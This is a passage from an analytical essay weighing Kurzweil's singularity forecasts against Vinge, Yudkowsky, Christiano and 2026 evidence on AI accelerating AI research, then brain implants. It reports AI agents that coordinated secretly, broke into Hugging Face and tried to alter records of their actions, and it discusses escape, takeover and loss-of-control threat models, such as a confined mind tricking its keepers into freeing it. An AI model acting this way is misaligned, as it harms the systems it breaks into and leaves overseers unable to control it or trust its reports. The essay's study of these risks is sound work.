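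Kurzweil's claim that AI will be "us" because it grows out of human civilisation sounds a lot like the idea that machines will be humanity's children. But children can outlive their parents, so someone could agree with Kurzweil that the machines will be humanity's heirs and still expect every living person to die.

Vernor Vinge was much less optimistic than either of them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that just includes Kurzweil's date of 2029. He expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. He considered physical extinction possible but was not sure it was the scariest outcome. Machines might also keep human-equivalent minds as components, each dedicated to a single task.

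Like Kurzweil, Vinge didn't think people could control a superintelligence. He imagined a confined mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, and so had a year to plan for every 32 seconds outside. Sooner or later it would give them helpful advice that would also set it free. He thought that building in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. He didn't think laws could prevent the singularity either, because whoever ignored them would gain too great an advantage.

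Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building machines, and thought it might well be easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in designing a human mind. But one of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that people have inherited instincts that make them treat competition as deadly. A machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. This objection is awkward for Kurzweil because it would apply even if the brain link worked perfectly and arrived on time.

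Vinge's best case was nevertheless very close to Kurzweil's forecast. He wrote that if people could have their most extravagant hopes, they would ask to become their own successors. Vinge was describing the most anyone could hope for, whereas Kurzweil expects his forecast to come true.

### Yudkowsky in a hurry

Yudkowsky began promoting the Singularity in 1996, as a teenager. Twirlip of Greymist (1996), a pseudonymous member of an Extropian discussion, quotes him as wanting to avoid the word "Extropian" because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

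Yudkowsky soon gave dates much earlier than Kurzweil's. In a 1999 email, *Re: Singularity?*, he estimated that AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't running things, and said he would like to finish by 2005. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a target of 2010, preferably 2005. A year later a correspondent teased him because his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He replied, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that the range still went up to 2020 but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. His main reason for the shift, given in another message in the exchange, was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a network of computers.

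Yudkowsky's dates were mostly targets for a project, and he said he was not projecting the course of the future. Unlike Kurzweil's, they depended on whether Yudkowsky was right about his own design.

*The Singularitarian Principles* explains why Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible". He believed that somebody would eventually create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, most likely through nanotechnology, and he wanted the superintelligence to come first because it could at least have a conscience. He also thought delay would leave more people to die of old age, at a time when 150,000 people were dying every day. He expected nanotechnology to cause a very short, planet-wide war, but opposed banning it because he thought a ban would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists.

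He even considered what would happen if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He suggested that people might still share the goal, since dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. This position is close to Moravec's and far from Kurzweil's.

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of a series of posts about his earlier mistakes, Yudkowsky recalls that he first saw the danger of extinction in 1997 or 1998, while arguing with people who thought nanotechnology would be easy to manage. He decided that AI therefore had to come before nanotechnology, which was already his plan, and says his mind "found reasons" to keep its old conclusions. Kurzweil also relies on strong AI to protect people from hostile nanobots. Yudkowsky's experience suggests that people can treat a newly noticed danger as another reason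 to continue with their plans, though it does not show that Kurzweil is wrong.

### The belief that changed

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people did. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes his argument. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it; if not, nothing is right or wrong, so it does not matter what the machine does. He could therefore ignore the second case and go ahead. He later decided that his mistake was to assume that whatever is right must also persuade every possible mind.

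Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky thought it would be unfair to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this wish, so he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality. He thought he was fixing a small flaw, but he now had to consider how to put a goal into a machine, and could no longer assume that the machine would find the right one by itself.

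The April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles* shows Eliezer Yudkowsky partway through abandoning this optimism. He says he was once sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and still calls this "probably true". This supports his later account of changing his mind, which would otherwise depend on his memory of events several years earlier.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how he gave up this optimism. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces elaborate designs without foresight, and writing a science fiction story about a device that forced a particular outcome without thinking. Looking for what intelligence, natural selection and the device had in common, he arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow part of what is possible.

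An AI of this kind takes in information and uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions. It scores those results with a rule called a utility function, then takes the actions that score highest. Its designers can change its goal by changing the utility function, without altering the rest of the machinery. A better model of the world makes the AI better at achieving its goal but doesn't change the goal. On this account, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still pursue a worthless goal.

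He then looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity. To the extent that the design made sense, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

Yudkowsky gave up a second belief at the same time. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says he had always felt that the Singularity was "invulnerable": if humanity survived long enough to reach it, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he started work on what he called Friendly AI, failure had not seemed real to him. He now decided that he should not build an AI until he knew it would be safe. He dates this to late 2002 but admits that he is unsure of the order of events. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index of the posts by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final change in 2003.

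None of these posts gives a new date for superintelligence. Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010 lapsed because they depended on his building the AI, and he no longer thought he was ready. But he did not assume that others would wait. In December 2002, in a message that a reader quotes below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence but that too few people would support it, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He has since argued that nobody can date human-level AI from computing power alone, because the date also depends on factors no one knows how to extrapolate. He became less willing to name a year but kept worrying that time was short, and in 2023 he called for a moratorium in an article for TIME.

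Yudkowsky's discovery does not directly refute Kurzweil, who expects AI to get good values from civilisation and not from intelligence itself. But it does mean that if AI fails to inherit those values, becoming more intelligent will not lead it to adopt them.

Others agreed that friendliness mattered but did not accept Yudkowsky's conclusion that he had to stop. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on the 2008 post that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that the two tasks could not be separated, because doing the right thing is the whole of the AI and cannot be added as a module.

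### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2007 Yudkowsky was annoyed that people were mixing up several ideas about the Singularity. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) separates them and gives each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than intuition suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions such as AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
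| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, leading quickly to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other. Accelerating technology could produce minds better than ours, and those minds could improve themselves and make the future very strange. Yudkowsky objects to the strong claims, which tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law to predict the world of 2099 assumes that people can foresee what superhuman minds will do and that those minds will not speed up the trend.

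He had approached the second problem years earlier in *Staring into the Singularity*, where he considered what happens to a two-year doubling time when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". If each doubling in speed takes the researchers two years of their own time, AIs that start at human level need two years for the first. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total approaches four years as doublings are added, although physical limits would stop the process long before the series ended.

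Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 combines two of the schools. It includes self-improving minds, but computing capacity in it still doubles about once a year long after machines have overtaken people. He can reply that his curve already includes the feedback from using computers to design computers. But human engineers have always been part of that loop, so the past curve can't show what would happen without them.

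The event horizon is just as awkward for Yudkowsky, because if nobody can predict anything about a world with superintelligence, nobody can predict that it will be deadly. He needs the weaker version, and his own example of the chess computer Deep Blue provides a good argument for it. A weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will win. In the same way, people might foresee that a superintelligence would get what it wanted without knowing how. To predict that it would be deadly, they would still need to know what it wanted. Some Extropians had also resisted Vinge's claim that the future would be opaque. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity with him by email, one of the first questions was whether people could understand posthumans.

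### One name, two institutions

The optimists and the worriers shared organisations for some time after they stopped agreeing. Yudkowsky and Atkins helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a self-improving AI, and it shifted its focus to safety as Yudkowsky changed his mind. Kurzweil advised the institute and was one of its directors for a few years. In 2006 he, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute where people from all three schools could present their views.

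Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to prepare leaders for accelerating change. It opened the following year at a NASA research centre in California. Diamandis was already known for the X Prize, which rewards teams for solving technical problems. In his 2012 book *Abundance*, written with Steven Kotler, he argued that technology could meet the basic needs of everyone on earth. He was mainly interested in what people could do with better technology, and his optimism does not depend on a theory of what a superintelligence would want.

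The Singularity Institute had tried to cause a singularity, but by late 2012 it was studying how to survive one. That December it transferred the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, which taught accelerating change. A month later the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel falls between the two sides. He and Cassio Pennachin edited the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which includes a chapter by Yudkowsky. Goertzel also served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, but in 2010 he publicly rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly end the human race. He thought researchers would learn how to make AGI beneficial by building early systems and experimenting with them. He has continued to promote and build AGI, and is much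 more confident than Yudkowsky that its goals can turn out well.

The British futurist David Wood, who chairs the group London Futurists, shares many of Kurzweil's hopes, including much longer lives and an end to scarcity. But in *The Singularity Principles* (2022) he criticises habits of thought that he calls the "Singularity Shadow". They include treating a particular date, or a good or bad outcome, as certain, being complacent about risk, and opposing regulation on principle. Kurzweil could be accused of being too certain about dates. He could also be accused of being too certain about the outcome, because he claims the Singularity is inevitable, although he does say that people could fail.

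Wood's title is almost the same as Yudkowsky's from 2000, but his advice is very different. He wants developers to question whether a technology is desirable, plan for rare disasters and reject systems that nobody can understand. If developers do not meet these conditions, he wants development to stop.

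## Would the change be gradual enough to correct mistakes?

Kurzweil expects progress to follow smooth curves, giving society time to adapt to each level of AI before the next one arrives. His other reasons for confidence depend on this one. He accepts that no purely technical safeguard would contain a superintelligence, so people would have to find and fix any serious mistake while the systems were still weak enough to overrule.

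### Smooth, slow and reversible

"Gradual" can mean at least three things here. Capability might rise smoothly, without jumps. It might rise slowly enough for regulators, courts and safety researchers to deal with one level before the next arrives. Or problems might show up early, while people can still undo them. Kurzweil's charts are evidence that capability rises smoothly, but safety depends on a slow enough pace and early warnings, and smooth growth doesn't guarantee either.

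Suppose the power of AI doubles every year from 2029 to 2045. The growth would be smooth, but sixteen doublings would multiply the starting level by 65,536, and half of that rise would come in the last year. In 2041, after twelve years of doubling, AI would have reached only about 6% of its final level. If a government needed five years to notice a danger, agree on a rule and enforce it, the rule would apply to systems 32 times as powerful as the ones that prompted it.

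Kurzweil could reply that multiples of computing power exaggerate the change. Test results tend to rise by similar amounts each time developers multiply the computing power behind a model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has followed this pattern over a very wide range. On that scale, the sixteen doublings are roughly equal steps. This is a fair point, but Kurzweil can't easily use it, because he treats a mind with a million times the capacity as a million times as intelligent. Without that assumption, his forecast for 2045 becomes much more modest.

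Kurzweil's favourite illustration of exponential growth also counts against him. In his 2001 essay, he tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. The emperor hands over spoonfuls, then bowls, then barrels. He starts to take notice only about halfway through the board, when he has given away some 4 billion grains, a large field's worth. The whole board would take 18 million trillion grains. In one version of the story the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor is beheaded.

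The rice grows just as smoothly in both versions, but the emperor survives in the second because he can still cancel the deal when he finally understands it. Kurzweil's lesson is that people overlook a technology while small amounts of it are doubling, until "seemingly out of nowhere, a technology explodes into view". That is a good reason to take his forecasts seriously, but it gives little support for expecting warnings in time to correct mistakes.

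### Why losing control does not alarm him

In the same essay, Kurzweil writes that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". He does not claim that ordinary people will keep up. He imagines scientists who think a million times faster than today's and make a century of progress in an hour. At that rate, they would make several centuries of progress while a parliamentary committee met for an afternoon.

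Kurzweil is not alarmed because the scientists in his example are enhanced people. An hour would feel like a century to them, which is plenty of time to hold a debate or repeat an experiment. If the people who correct mistakes speed up along with the machines that make them, they have as many chances to step in as before. This reasoning holds only if enhancement comes first, and only for work that faster thinking can speed up. A vaccine trial, for example, would still have to wait for people's immune systems to respond.

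Kurzweil offers a different reassurance for people who stay unenhanced. He expects superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to them, and he thinks looking after them would take only a trivial part of the intelligences' power. But being able to look after people easily doesn't show that the intelligences would want to, and by then biological people would have no way of correcting them if they did not.

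### The argument for an explosion

The opposing view is that AI might pass through the levels near human ability so quickly that nobody has time to adapt. It builds on I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

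In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people will build human-level AI, that AI beyond human level will follow soon after, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle intervenes.

Getting from human-level AI to something better requires a method that people can extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing more of it does not make anyone more intelligent. Training a neural network is a more promising method because developers can use a larger network, more data or a better procedure. The last step, to superintelligence, requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers whether this could fail because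 intelligence has an upper limit, returns diminish, or the kind of intelligence that improves does not help with design.

Growth depends heavily on the returns to self-improvement. If a system improves itself by 10%, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain levels off at about 21%. If every generation is 10% better than the last, growth is exponential, and the system is ten times better after about 25 generations. If each improvement is larger than the last, the growth rate keeps rising until something stops it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good overlooks this when he writes "unquestionably", because even if a machine is better than people at designing machines, each new improvement can still be harder than the last.

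In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how much additional thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection kept favouring larger brains for millions of years, which suggests that the benefits of better cognition did not fall off steeply. He also argues that the history of science is a poor guide to what AI would do, because science has grown by adding researchers whose brains stay the same, and a thousand ordinary scientists may not be able to do the work of one much better mind.

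Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem and did not claim to have measured the returns. The evidence from evolution shows that better brains were worth having. It is less informative about how hard they were to find, because evolution's search method did not improve along with the brains it produced.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued for a more gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). His main point is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. That AI will already be valuable, so companies will use it and progress will speed up before the better one exists. A sudden jump would require AI to go from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful with little in between, which is rare in technologies that many people are working hard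 to improve.

He also questions the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so large improvements were easy to make once those abilities became useful to human ancestors. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should have left fewer easy gains.

This is similar to Kurzweil's view, but what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would still be very fast. He defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the economy doubles in 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world has seen, and the warning would consist of a few years of such growth.

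Christiano also doesn't infer from gradual change that things will go well. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he describes people handing more and more decisions to systems that are good at reaching measurable targets, such as profits or reported crime, while what those targets were meant to represent gets worse. People lose control without any single day marking the loss, because each step looks like an improvement by the available measures. By the time the harm is clear, society depends on the systems too heavily to remove them. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Someone can therefore fully accept Kurzweil's claim that change will be continuous and still expect a considerable chance of disaster.

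Christiano's argument gives Kurzweil some support if AI's effects on the economy come first, because everyone would notice them. So far those effects have been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But AI has greatly changed the work of AI researchers over the same period.

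### What AI is doing to AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects AI laboratories' own figures on the automation of research and development (R&D). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26% of Anthropic's R&D with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

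OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth in its use of AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August.

Most of these numbers measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster they progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but eight times as much code doesn't make a program eight times better. People are also bad at judging their own gains. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took longer to finish their work with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

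METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, tried to measure the pace of progress by spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times after allowing for other uncertainties. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the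 most important stages of training by itself.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, which is its main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The study also covers only one company and relies on tests, which favour tasks that are easy to score.

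Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Capability comes from both computing power and better software, so if computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, saying they were about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI.

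### Does the feedback sustain itself?

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from programmers getting help with their code to an AI that builds its successor alone. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training computation, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest usable model it happens when

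(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1. Past data on computation and test scores suggest that the response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining number, which measures how much research productivity rises with capability, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the Epoch index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

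To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. At the start of that period, AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers, but staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, and the authors think even the fourfold figure is too high. A gain of 15% a point would have required a ninefold gain overall. They conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining, but that the feedback seemed to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

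METR's November figures cast some doubt on that conclusion. The twelvefold gain was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in five points, so the gain between the two models would have exceeded the 15% threshold if the new model was less than five points ahead. These figures are again self-reports, and they cover people's work rather than the whole research effort, much of which is waiting for computers. Still, the 9% was an average over a period that began when AI helped little, so the recent figure could be well above it.

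METR's finding and the September calculation are compatible. Anthropic's computing power and staff were both still growing during its fast year, so AI could have doubled the pace even if it couldn't have sustained that pace alone.

The acceleration could also be brief if AI improves only part of the work, a case Cunningham and colleagues consider. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them practically free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. AI might also get much better at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as speeding up code, without improving at judgements that take years to check. It would then make AI research faster before it did much for medicine or the economy. This would limit the danger for a time, but it would also remove the visible economic warning that Christiano describes.

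### After full automation

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI took over all of the research. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

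Their model of what follows resembles Kurzweil's equation for the growth of knowledge. A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the work, E grows in proportion to A, so A ends up raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the model gives these figures:

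| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Software quality, against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times |

After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so what originally took a year would take five weeks. A single formula produces every row of the table, without any jumps, so an intelligence explosion of this kind would satisfy Kurzweil's requirement of a smooth curve.

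The inputs are so uncertain that the explosion may not happen. For two of the three areas, the 90% intervals for r include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Researchers need computers for experiments, and if the experiments have to grow along with the models, millions of automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting for computers. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed but consistent with an explosion, and say policymakers should prepare for one now.

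### Less time to notice and repair

A faster pace does the most harm where AI speeds up a threat more than the response. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence could both run at the speed of AI, so Kurzweil's example of an "immune system" against computer viruses may apply better there than in biology.

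AI could speed up safety research too, and it might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Chan and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that AI could hasten brain-computer interfaces that help people think faster, which is close to Kurzweil's own hope. But Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research will lose the expertise they need to spot its mistakes, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build.

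One warning came in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. People found out and could still act on what they learned, as Kurzweil's premise requires. But the agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done, and if more capable systems succeeded at that, people might not find out about a similar incident.

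The public may also be adapting to less capable systems than developers already have. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, and Rodriguez describes them as better than anything the public had seen. Capability could rise smoothly inside a company while everyone else sees a large step at each release. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger steps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Rodriguez makes the related point that developers have less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next.

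Anthropic had planned for such a warning. It set a threshold at which AI would double the pace of progress, and intended to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. By early November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, interpreted the results as showing that Anthropic's models had already reached it. So within about three months, a company with full access to its own data was unsure whether it had reached its own threshold.

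### Telling acceleration from explosion

Anthropic's scores rose at a steady rate until about October 2025 and roughly twice as fast afterwards. This change does not by itself show that an explosion has begun. If the new rate stays constant, the company has moved to a faster but steady pace. In an explosion, the rate would keep increasing, and one increase cannot show whether there will be another. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the gains compound and superintelligence arrives within a year, assumes further increases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a similar date for fully self-improving AI, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

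A better test would separate the feedback from everything else that is growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. At 1.1, for example, an initial gain of 1% would be producing gains of 2.6% ten cycles later, and at 0.9 the gains would have shrunk to 0.35%. The two cases look similar for the first few cycles, especially when spending on computers is already driving fast progress. AI development could therefore become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it could also be very fast without being self-amplifying.

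Ord also points to the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to feed into the next system. Capability can reach infinity on a definite date only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Training runs and experiments take time, so Ord thinks there is likely a limit to how short it can get. Kurzweil also expects growth to stay finite, but finite growth can still be fast. A system that starts at 1 and adds the square of its current level in each generation would go to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At six months a generation, that would take two and a half years, and the last step alone would multiply its capability by about 1,800.

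The most useful things to measure are therefore how much research each improvement in AI adds, how long a generation takes, and whether progress still speeds up after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. Chan and colleagues note that much of this information exists only inside the companies, and that estimating the returns to research requires knowing how a company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which companies do not publish. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's line bent in October 2025, but most of the evidence about why it bent, and whether it will bend again, is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

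## Can enhanced humans keep pace with AI?

Kurzweil proposes that people keep up with fast-improving AI by linking their brains to the computers that run it. Anything that makes the computers more capable, he argues, will then make the people more capable too. This depends on a device that nobody has built and on what a person would still contribute to a mind made almost entirely of machinery. Kurzweil discusses the person's contribution much less than the device.

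### How the link would work

Kurzweil describes the design in his 2001 essay. A person would inject or even swallow billions of nanobots, and the bloodstream would carry them into the brain. Capillaries there run very close to the neurons, so a nanobot could detect when a nearby neuron fired, make it fire, or prevent it from firing. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute had already built "neuron transistors" that did all this without touching the cell.

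The nanobots would exchange radio signals with each other and with computers outside the body. When a neuron fired, one nanobot could signal another on the far side of the brain to stimulate a neuron there. The two neurons would then behave as though a nerve fibre joined them. The signal could also go to a simulated neuron in a computer, whose output would come back the same way. Kurzweil considers nanobots much better than implants, which surgeons can put in only a few places. Nanobots could work throughout the brain, take new software, and leave on command.

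He also cites an experiment in San Diego in which researchers wired electronic neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an all-biological one. Living neurons will evidently respond to artificial ones that send the right signals. The experiment helps less with the harder problem of working out which signals to send for a thought.

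Kurzweil wants to connect the cloud to the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, because he thinks the neocortex is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers that the cloud could extend. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he puts their number at about 300 million. Those at the bottom respond to things like the crossbar of a letter A, those further up to whole words, and those at the top to qualities such as irony. He compares adding more recognisers above these to the growth of our ancestors' neocortex over the past two million years, which he credits with making language and art possible. He therefore expects new kinds of thought as well as faster thought.

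### What implants can do in late 2026

Today's brain-computer interfaces are much simpler. Surgeons place electrodes in or near the areas of the brain that control movement. The patient tries to move a paralysed hand, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which movement, then uses them to move a cursor or choose letters.

| System | How it reaches the brain | Electrodes | People | Reported performance |
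|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's N1 | A robot inserts flexible threads into the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | 8 to 10 bits per second with a cursor, or up to 40 words a minute |
| Synchron's Stentrode | A surgeon threads a mesh tube through a vein to the motor cortex | 16 | Ten in its first two trials | Simple selections on a screen |
| Paradromics' Connexus | A surgeon inserts fine wires into the cortex | 421 | Two planned at the start of its first trial | Over 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark |

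A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits can pick out one option from 1,024. According to the company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a healthy person using a computer mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several of Neuralink's patients have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week.

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. By November 2026 it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on when deciding whether to approve a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant is still experimental and that a successful trial would not automatically bring approval.

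These devices are improving far more slowly than Kurzweil's curve. The three patients in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. The increase from 3.7 to about 10 bits per second took nearly nine years, or one doubling every six years. This rate is only approximate because the tests were not identical. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, predicted in 2024 that the company would beat the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come".

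More electrodes don't necessarily bring more speed. Some threads pulled out of the first patient's brain, leaving only 10 to 15% of his electrodes working, yet Musk said the patient had still doubled the world record. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another recent trial, in which two participants used the same system. One, who had a spinal injury, typed 22 words a minute with few errors, while the other, who had a progressive nerve disease, typed more slowly.

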